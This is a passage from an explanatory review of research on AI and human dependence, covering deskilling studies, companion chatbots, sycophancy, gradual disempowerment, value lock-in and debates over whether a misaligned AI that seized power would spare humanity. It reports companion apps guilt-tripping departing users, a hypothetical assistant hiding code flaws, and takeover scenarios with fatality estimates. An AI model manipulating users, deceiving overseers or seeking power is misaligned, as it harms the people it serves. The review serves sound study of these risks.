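The difference is small, and three weeks is a short time. But the result suggests that an AI can lower people's opinion of human company without criticising anyone, by being easier to talk to. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

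### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

The quickest test is to give people an AI and then take it away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let a random half of their participants use GPT-5 on a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. People who had used the AI solved 57% of those three problems, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74%.

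That experiment had a flaw. Liu, Christian and colleagues excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with an AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a test before the AI was available, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). People in the AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

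The AI group had missed some practice, and perhaps had less patience for work that had just been effortless, but they wouldn't have forgotten fractions in 15 minutes. Participants also earned nothing extra for right answers, so they had little reason to persist. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people with no AI. Users chose how to use the AI, so this comparison isn't randomised, but the groups had done about equally well beforehand.

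In a study closer to real work, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then tested everyone without it. The AI group averaged 50% on the test and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary, and the AI hadn't made the work significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

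These programmers failed to gain a new skill rather than losing one they already had. Those who asked the assistant for explanations averaged 65% or more, while those who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged below 40%, though each of these groups had only two to seven people.

Other randomised experiments support the idea that the kind of help matters. Liu, Christian and colleagues cite work by Bastani and colleagues in which GPT-4 lowered high-school students' later unaided results in mathematics, but a version designed as a tutor did less harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised participants' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, and people who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most.

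None of this establishes a lasting loss of skill, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out. To establish that, researchers need to observe people who already had a skill and used AI for months, and so far they have done this only in non-randomised studies.

In the best-known case, Budzyń and colleagues compared bowel examinations that 19 experienced Polish doctors carried out without AI, before and after their clinics began using AI for other patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the share of examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the second group of patients may have been different, and each period lasted only three months.

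A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The margin of error includes a modest decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Their results afterwards, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as before.

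AI may even help beginners learn the job. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later examinations, but the study included only six doctors and relied on existing records.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted practice generally improved more slowly. This wasn't true of users linked to elite contests, who may have used AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. Slower learners might turn to AI more, so we can't tell from the records whether the AI use or the slow improvement came first.

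Together, these studies are good evidence that letting AI do an exercise prevents people from learning from it, but weak evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have.

### Do people become attached to companion chatbots?

Some users clearly become attached to Claude. Sharma and colleagues found users who had given it a name and an anniversary date, kept files to preserve its "memory", and dreaded reaching a conversation's length limit. Many of these users called the relationship real. Claude's most common role, though, was substitute therapist.

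Whether chatbots cause loneliness is much less clear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot for four weeks. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Only the first result comes from the random assignment. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so we would expect the second even if chatbots did no harm. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that about a quarter of the conversations with marked dependence on the AI came from people whose human support had collapsed.

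*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compares three weeks of chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, with three weeks of word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. This is decent evidence that the average person doesn't form a strong habit of using companion chatbots in three weeks, but it can't rule out severe attachment in a small minority, which an average would hide.

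### How can human and AI biases strengthen each other?

An AI that learns from people can pick up a slight bias in their judgements, exaggerate it and pass it back. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) demonstrated this in experiments with 1,401 people. Participants became more biased after interacting with a biased AI, and the effect was larger than when people interacted with one another. This was partly because the AI amplified the bias and partly because of how people regarded the AI. Participants often didn't notice the AI's influence.

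Suppose managers are slightly too quick to think quiet applicants lack ambition. A company trains an AI on their ratings, and the AI marks quiet applicants down a little more consistently than the managers did. A manager who sees its scores all day may start to judge quiet people more harshly, and her new ratings then become training data.

A similar loop can form within a single conversation, even if the AI says nothing false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to find the hidden rule behind number sequences. When the AI supplied examples that fitted their current guess, they grew more confident but were less likely to find the rule. Random examples worked better because some contradicted the guess.

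### Haven't people always handed work to tools?

People have handed skills over to machines before, often sensibly. Few regret that calculators replaced long division. Many people who delegate to AI also seem to stay in charge. Researchers at Stanford studied Claude conversations from the spring of 2026 in a pilot scheme run by Anthropic. Over half the conversations involved delegating work with real consequences, but in nearly three-quarters the user set the direction, and users generally adapted what Claude produced. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, 37% of whom described taking on work that had been beyond them before.

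However, people can do something with AI without having learned it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people did better on logic puzzles with AI help than they did later without it. Someone who judges her skill by her assisted work may delegate more than she would if she knew what she was giving up. People don't always misjudge how much they have learned, though. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI reported learning less than those who didn't.

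AI also differs from a calculator in how much people need to check its work. A calculator almost never makes a mistake, so its users rarely have problems because they can't do long division. AI systems do make mistakes, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the skill that suffered most was the one programmers need to find those mistakes. A hospital or a software company could lose that skill without noticing, even if each employee had a good reason to delegate.

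### Whose aims does this dependence serve?

Researchers did not find an AI weakening people to advance a goal of its own in any of these studies. The clearest case of anyone's aims being served involves companies. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used guilt or fear of missing out to manipulate users who tried to say goodbye. These tactics made people stay longer, which served the commercial aim of keeping users engaged at the expense of what they had just said they wanted.

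Sycophancy is a less certain case. Users reward it, so it can serve a training objective, but this doesn't mean companies' training always increases it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 conversations designed to tempt an AI into disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed how common disempowering answers were. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic.

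The experiments on skills show only that people came to depend on AI. GPT-5 gave people answers to fraction problems because they asked for them, and it gained nothing when they did worse alone. Dependence could still help a misaligned AI that did nothing to cause it. If a coding assistant deliberately hid a flaw in a program, programmers who had learned the software by delegating work to the assistant would probably be the least likely to find the flaw.

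## Could society and human evolution adapt to AI without any AI planning it?

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, requires no AI that seeks power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states now provide much of what people want.
2. They do this partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
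3. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, AI pursues the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The three systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads to the others.
6. People could therefore lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps even to feed themselves.

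The second step matters most, and it is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people.

For over a century, about 60% of economic output in the United States has gone to pay for labour. People can buy things because they earn wages, and they earn wages because someone needs their work. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others, but AI might be able to do the new jobs too. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. If that is right, a few years of rising pay would not show that workers were safe.

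A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded government to "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil and can more easily ignore their citizens. This comparison is their best real-world evidence, but Norway found oil and stayed democratic, so a country with strong institutions may be able to keep them.

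Culture has also depended on people. A sect that ruins its followers eventually has none left, which limits how harmful a lasting idea can be. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that culture has had to keep people productive, and so alive, and that this limit would disappear once AI made human labour obsolete. AI systems could keep repeating an idea even if it harmed people. Human artists might also start making work for AI audiences, much as some already cater to recommendation algorithms.

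Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of an idea spreading through AI. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. But the harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to keep Sydney from appearing, so the example also shows people countering that spread.

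In the milder version of disempowerment, people get richer while AI makes a growing share of the decisions, so it might not feel like a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences for their art than ever but little influence over the states around them. In the severe version, companies stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive because serving machines pays better.

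### How could one change feed another?

The links between the three systems can spread harm as well as limit it. A healthy state might restrain a harmful economy, and voters might restrain the state, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes.

| System | What it has needed from people | What AI could supply instead | How the change could spread |
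|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour and customers | Workers, managers and eventually buyers | Companies that profit from AI lobby against limits on it |
| Culture | Authors and attention | Songs, news, company and even an audience | People who are fond of AI companions oppose rules against them |
| State | Taxes, officials and soldiers | Revenue from AI companies, automated offices and policing | A government with less need of its citizens shapes what they read and hear |

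Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI. The company spends some of the savings on lobbying for looser rules, which let other companies replace their drivers too. The drivers' union then has fewer members and less money to resist the next change. All of this can happen without the AI having any goals or anyone wanting people in general to lose power.

Protecting people from the effects of AI can make them dependent in new ways. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would prevent poverty. But citizens would then rely on the state for their living, and the state would no longer rely on their taxes. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would also gain power over what they could see. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people come to rely more on whichever system still serves them.

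This objection to redistribution is serious, but it seems too pessimistic about voting. Dependence on the state becomes dangerous mainly when elections stop deciding who runs it. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money, and politicians still find them hard to ignore.

### Can people and AI lock in each other's beliefs?

People and AI also influence each other in a loop, since models learn from people who have learned from models. This loop could produce value lock-in, in which some beliefs or values become so dominant that the alternatives nearly disappear. Glickman and Sharot's experiments showed that a biased AI can make people more biased. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask what happens to a whole population when the loop repeats many times.

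In their mathematical model, each person gathers imperfect evidence about an unknown quantity and reports an opinion to an AI. The AI combines the opinions and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains their opinion, so they count that opinion twice. They then report their new, more confident opinion to the AI, and the cycle repeats.

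Whether the group finds the truth depends on trust. A trust level of 1 means taking a report at face value, and 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as precise as it claims to be. The group settles on a false belief if

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 people and both trust levels at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so slightly more trust on either side crosses the threshold. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above it, recycled opinion gains weight exponentially while fresh evidence arrives at a steady rate, and early mistakes are never corrected.

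The threshold looks alarmingly low for a chatbot with millions of users, though people may trust each report less as the group gets larger. The model also leaves out any knowledge the AI has of its own and people's ability to check facts. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that such factors work against lock-in but leave open whether they would prevent it.

They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing people with opinions drawn from an online debating forum. Another copy played a trusted authority that read everyone's views and announced a summary. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers told the simulated people to consult the authority and specified how much to trust it, so some convergence was to be expected.

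Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in among real users, in about 838,000 conversations held over a year on a site that offered access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, though other measures were less consistent. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

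These records are compatible with a feedback loop, but they contain only what people typed, which is weak evidence of what they believed. Someone might stop asking about religion after finding that a new version writes good code, yet keep the same faith. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want randomised trials.

An AI could also lock people in one at a time, by holding each of them to their own past. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of its user's values. Conditions in society slowly change, and people adjust their values to fit. But the assistant's estimate is always somewhat out of date, and its influence pulls the user back towards it. For one user under steady change, the distance between the user's values and the ones that would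 suit current conditions settles at

(speed of change ÷ user's learning speed) × (1 + assistant's pull ÷ assistant's updating speed)

With the paper's standard settings, a user without an assistant lags by 0.002 ÷ 0.05 = 0.04 units. An assistant whose pull equals its updating speed doubles the lag to 0.08, and one with five times that pull raises the lag to 0.24.

Users can't easily notice that their values are becoming outdated, because the assistant's values fall behind with them and the gap between the two stays the same, however strong the pull. In the model, people stop using an assistant when it misjudges their values, so they keep using one that shares their outdated values. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

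The lag gets worse if institutions follow public opinion. Suppose they adapt to people's values as quickly as people learn from their conditions. By the paper's formula, society then changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, or at a third with the standard assistant added.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants should learn faster and reduce their influence when users are struggling to adapt. But their model assumes that society is always changing in the right direction. The paper concedes that if a country were sliding into persecution, an assistant that kept people attached to their old values might do some good. The simulation also has no births or deaths, so it can't predict what would happen to children who grow up with such assistants.

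Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will make culture change too fast for people to develop defences, whereas the lock-in models predict that it will change too little. Both could happen if people's values stagnated while machines produced a stream of new ideas around them. So far, the evidence from real users is too weak to support either prediction with much confidence.

### Could AI change human evolution?

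AI could affect human evolution, though genes change more slowly than opinions. Natural selection happens when people with some genes leave more descendants than people with others, so AI could affect it by influencing who meets, who has children and whose children survive. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks considered these possibilities in a 2024 paper, which he summarises in the Live Science article *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*. He admits that they involve considerable speculation.

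One of his suggestions is that AI might continue a trend toward smaller brains. Human brains have shrunk over recent millennia, perhaps because writing and shared knowledge left each person with less to remember, and smaller heads would make births safer. But leaving memory unused doesn't change the genes a person passes on. Brains would shrink in this way only if people with genes for smaller brains had more surviving children than others.

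Brooks also discusses "artificial intimacy", technology that imitates friendship or romance. Our descendants might feel less lonely without human company, or become warier of anyone they meet through a screen. If people who preferred AI partners had fewer children, any genes behind that preference would become rarer, and humanity would evolve to be more resistant to AI companions.

A standard formula from genetics, the breeder's equation, gives a sense of the time this would take:

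change per generation = heritability × (average among parents − average among everyone)

Heritability here is roughly the share of the variation in a trait that parents can pass on through their genes. Suppose it is 0.3 for docility, and AI affects who has children so that parents are, on average, 0.1 standard deviations more docile than the population. Docility would then rise by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, and a rise of one standard deviation would take about 33 generations, or more than 900 years. AI would have to keep having this effect all that time, though the technology changes every few months.

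AI could affect population size much sooner. If many people chose chatbots over partners, births could fall within a few years, although chatbots might also help shy people find a partner.

Researchers would also need to compare any change with what would have happened without AI. An article in The Conversation on the next 10,000 years of human evolution predicts that people will become more agreeable and have smaller brains, "a bit like a golden retriever", simply because past trends will continue. So even a clear shift towards docility would not by itself be evidence of AI's influence.

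A more radical proposal is that humans and AI could merge into one evolutionary unit, much as two microbes once combined to form the ancestor of complex cells. In *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg imagine people providing reproduction and energy while AI handles information. They note that AI already influences people's choice of partners. That influence is far from inheriting an AI the way cells inherit their parts, and they describe the idea of a merger as speculative.

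Deliberate selection could work faster. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a speculative forum post, describes a superintelligence that breeds people for compliance, calm or specialised talents, and uses gene editing and artificial wombs to avoid waiting for generations to pass. This scenario requires both a plan and a takeover, because the AI would need control over human reproduction. A milder version could happen without either if fertility clinics let an AI rank embryos and most parents accepted its first choice. If the ranking slightly favoured placid children, it could affect a whole generation before anyone noticed. But parents would still be making the choice, and a regulator could change the ranking.

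### Is AI domesticating people?

Wolves began to turn into dogs about 30,000 years ago without anyone planning it. People chased away or killed the more aggressive wolves, and the calmer ones stayed near the camp and bred. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a Gresham College lecture, Jones (2026) uses this example to argue that AI could tame people through comfort instead of force. In a "dog" life, AI orders a person's groceries, detects illness early and arranges company, and the person gradually stops providing for themselves. In a "cat" life, AI helps, but people can refuse it or leave. In a "fish" life, a person lives in a wholly engineered environment and stays healthy only while it keeps working.

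The analogy fits dependence well. Jones's most concrete case is the sensors that monitor older people at home, track their routines and call for help after a fall. Families have good reasons to install them, but the system also comes to define what counts as normal behaviour. His own team tried an alternative that gave the data back to residents as heatmaps, objects and stories, so that they could make sense of it themselves. Jones calls this kind of restraint "re-wilding". (Whether AI would wrong a contented human pet is a separate question.)

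It fits docility less well. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* describes a future in which cameras and databases put disruptive people on no-fly and no-ride lists, while obedient people enjoy cheap robotaxis. That would reward good behaviour, but people would learn docility rather than inherit it, and their children could unlearn it if the rules changed.

Other differences also weaken the analogy. Wolves can breed at about two years old, so selection acted on many more generations of wolves than it would on people over the same period. Humans also controlled which wolves survived near the camp, whereas no AI decides which of its users have children. And humans had a clear reason to get rid of aggressive wolves, but a chatbot company wants bad-tempered customers as much as placid ones.

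So far, people have done more to domesticate AI than AI has done to domesticate people. Developers train models to be obliging, discard versions that users dislike and can produce a new generation within months. If AI domesticates people at all, it will probably do so through habits, laws and technology long before human genes change much.

The Mercatus Center considers human domestication much more likely than extinction, partly because an AI would need people to pay its server bills and repair its cables. But robots could remove that need.

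### What could correct the drift?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the change. People notice what is happening to them and resist. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines two decades later. During its 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union, demanded rules on the use of AI. AI now threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

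Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would slide in the same direction. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls what AI companies do. If one country's citizens lost influence, other countries could see the result and choose differently.

These are good reasons to doubt a smooth, worldwide decline. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI weakens the tools people would use to resist. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, and a protest frightens a government that relies on human police. On this view, resistance works best early, while employers and governments still depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that an AI-run security service could stop unrest before it grew, though this is a prediction about future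 technology.

If an AI manager makes worse decisions than a human one, companies that keep their human managers will have a competitive advantage. But competition offers no protection when the AI is better at making money and worse for the public. That protection has to come from law, and a country that restricts AI on its own may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore favour international coordination, along with mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue that would help pay for human participation.

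It is also unclear who would gain from gradual disempowerment. Nobody has shown that AI systems would, and the obvious winners at each step are people, such as shareholders and officials. If every AI did what its owner wanted, a few people might become very powerful instead of all humans losing power. Kulveit and colleagues answer that even owners may lose control, because those who hold back for the public's sake lose out to those who don't. Whether owners could agree to hold back together is perhaps the most important disagreement here, and such agreements have a mixed record.

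Losing relative power need not be a catastrophe. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, notes that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and that most people don't regard this as a bad thing. Kulveit and colleagues use the same history to argue that owning shares in AI companies might not protect people's influence for long, since English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs despite their property. Both points can be true, but the aristocrats lost power to other humans, who had human needs and lived under the same laws, which may be why their decline was so comfortable.

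Researchers still have no agreed way to recognise gradual disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful minimum standard, under which humanity is permanently disempowered only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A country that let AI run its tax office for ten years would not meet that standard if it still had officials who could take over the work and a government with the power to make them do it.

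## Would AI systems that took power keep humans alive?

If a misaligned AI seized power, people might not live long enough to be reshaped. Many researchers doubt that a takeover will happen, partly because of Gallow's and Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence. No experiment shows what would happen after a takeover, so estimates of the probability that humans would survive are personal judgements, all conditional on a takeover.

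### Why would an AI kill people it has nothing against?

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would have two reasons to kill everyone.

One reason an AI might not keep humans alive is that it could use our matter and energy for something else. Living things store energy, and an AI would gain by burning them whenever they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. The Sun offers far more energy, but the AI could harvest both. Even if it ignored living things, it might surround the Sun with collectors, which would freeze the Earth.

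The other reason is a version of the obstacle argument. People might build a rival superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever. This reason is weaker, at least for an AI that already holds all power. As one commenter replied, running several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with keeping that person alive.

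### How much would it cost to spare people?

In a reply to Soares's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He considers near-certainty unjustified because an AI would gain so little by killing everyone, which he estimates at between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could ever obtain.

Most of that comes from delay. The universe is expanding, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer distant galaxies. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI by about a month, which is very little in a project that lasts billions of years.

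If sparing people is so cheap, even a tiny preference for their survival could decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on protecting nature or helping strangers they hardly care about. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy and numerous too, so one of them might well favour the civilisation that built it. (One of them might also be a dislike of people, and that too could decide the matter.)

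Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big*, objects that being able to afford a kindness doesn't make anyone perform it. The Earth takes up about 0.454 billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving us our sunlight would cost an AI that share of the Sun's output. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune is

$170,000,000,000 × 0.000000000454 ≈ $77

and Arnault won't send you $77. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a low price is enough. But Christiano also argues that a motive is likely, and the comparison doesn't touch that. Arnault has never heard of you, whereas an AI trained on human writing would know a great deal about people.

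A subtler objection is that "caring slightly" about humans may not lead an AI to save them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, relies on much the same argument as Christiano's. In the comments, a reader imagines someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. This person buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, yet always find a better use for the galaxies it would have to give up to save them.

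Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an agent gives up a small share of its resources, however much it could do with them. He says that even people who try to maximise the total good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. So the argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so takes few resources depends on the AI having something like a human reluctance to destroy what already exists. An AI that only ranked possible arrangements of matter would lack that reluctance, and nobody knows which kind of AI training would produce.

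### Would slight concern leave people as they are?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from slight concern in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for everything it reads about. Even if it did care about people, they think its other preferences would distort how it acted on that concern. Humans who love nature might still remove parasites and the mosquitoes that kill children if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably also want to change it.

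They also think that a wish for "free people getting what they want" is too vague to protect anyone. An AI could grant every wish without safeguards, including somebody's wish for humanity to end. It could also hold people to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years.

Christiano took up this point in another exchange with Soares, arguing that someone who wants to help a weaker creature will normally try something else if they see that it hates the help. People can say clearly that they don't want to be killed or remade, so he thought an AI would need a strange sort of kindness to do it anyway. Soares answered that people's preferences aren't very consistent. They might approve of each small step and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start, as Alice ended up content with her fast food.

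Christiano seems right about the extreme cases, since an AI would need little insight to see that people object to being killed. Soares's point is stronger for slow changes that nobody protests. The exchange also moved Soares somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them. If he is right, slight concern for humans would make an AI more likely to keep people alive, but also more likely to reshape them.

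### Could someone else pay for human survival?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them if another party, such as aliens it met as it spread through space, would pay for them. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call such a sale the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living. But in their version, the AI sells aliens a record of the people it has killed, and the aliens run digital copies of them for their own purposes.

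The aliens would also have to want humans in particular. A commenter on Greenblatt's estimate points out that most kind aliens might be just as satisfied with a trillion other happy beings. Some buyers might prefer a frozen sample to a living civilisation that had changed for millions of years.

A stranger proposal is acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes how this could work. Suppose humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and comes to control much of the universe. Humanity then runs many simulations of societies like ours, in which a misaligned AI has just taken over. The simulators give the simulated AI ten real planets if it commits to leaving its humans alone, but at most a computer to run on if it harms them.

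Now suppose that a misaligned AI takes over in the real world. It can't tell whether it is in a simulation. If p is the probability that it is, sparing people gains it ten planets with probability p and costs it the Earth with probability 1 − p. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare people if

10p > 1 − p

which is true whenever p is more than 1/11, or about 9%.

Matolcsi's offer of ten planets would compensate the AI only for the planet it gave up. If sparing people also delayed its expansion by a month, the AI could lose whole galaxies, far more than the offer would make up for. A successful humanity could offer more, but only if it succeeded often enough to provide all the compensation.

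Soares doubts that AI systems that took power would keep humans alive. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he stresses that an AI that wants paperclips will cooperate only when cooperating gets it more paperclips. Matolcsi accepts this point and quotes three further objections Soares made to proposals like Matolcsi's.

- **Success may be too rare.** Giving humanity a 20% chance expresses our own uncertainty. It doesn't mean that humanity succeeds in 20% of the possible worlds that branch off from ours. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips in a row, the survivors could hardly buy a single star for the losers. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better, especially if one counts all the worlds that branched off 200 years ago.
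- **The survivors wouldn't know what to offer.** Different misaligned AIs would want different things. Matolcsi replies that the simulators don't need to guess, because they can watch the AI in their simulation and let it use its planets as it likes.
- **The survivors might prefer to spend their resources on themselves.** Matolcsi replies that a few people could pay on their own, and he promises to be one of them.

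His second reply is convincing. His third is plausible but depends on people keeping a promise in a future nobody can foresee. The first objection matters most, and neither man can establish how often humanity succeeds. The proposal also requires an AI to take the idea of a simulation seriously before it has done anything irreversible, which is a lot to rely on.

### How does Greenblatt reach his estimate?

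Greenblatt estimates that about half of all living people would die after a takeover, and that humanity would go extinct in about a quarter of cases. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, but his reasoning is clear enough to check.

Greenblatt uses "death" broadly, to include changing someone without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as dying, or so much that they become an extremely different person. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, he would count everyone as dead. He thinks this is unlikely, but his figures cover both killing people and changing them in these ways. He defines extinction as a takeover that leads to the death, in this sense, of every human within 300 years.

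He considers three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industry makes the Earth unlivable, for instance by boiling the oceans | 15% | A further 10% chance that it kills a large share of people |
| The AI wants to kill people or remake them | 4% | A further 4% chance that it kills many people |
| Fighting during the takeover, or killings to secure it | 5%, if industry hasn't killed everyone | About 25% of people on average, including the extinction cases |

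The figures for industry depend on the argument from small motivations. Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive at 85%, whether because it cares or because someone would pay it. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough. The AI might be impatient, for example, or locked in a race with other AIs that it couldn't afford to lose. This gives

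0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about a 70% chance that the motivation exists and suffices. He raises this slightly because the AI might care a good deal more than the minimum, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The total is

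0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

This is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill half of humanity and spare the other half.

The result depends heavily on the 85%. One commenter puts the chance that an AI would have even a small motivation to keep humans alive at no more than 10–15%. At 15%, the chance that the motivation existed and was enough would fall to 0.15 × 0.80 = 12%, and industry would probably kill nearly everyone.

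Much of the 85% depends on trade with aliens or simulators. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gives only a 35% chance that an AI would care enough on its own to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gives a 75% chance that trade would make it worthwhile, provided that the AI takes such trade seriously and nobody offers more for some other outcome. Without trade, his first calculation would become 0.35 × 0.80 = 28%. Anyone who thinks such trade is far-fetched should therefore expect many more deaths than Greenblatt does.

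On reflection, Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic and put the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity, or do something similarly bad to them, at about 35%.

Greenblatt's estimate of deaths during the takeover draws partly on human coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Critics reply that a general who seizes power needs people to rule, but an AI might not. Greenblatt answers that rulers whose income comes from minerals also need few citizens, and that bloodshed can provoke resistance. A patient AI could gain power gradually without ever having a reason to massacre people. But an AI only slightly stronger than humanity couldn't count on winning that way, and Greenblatt agrees that a weaker AI would probably kill more people.

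### Why does Levin expect far more deaths?

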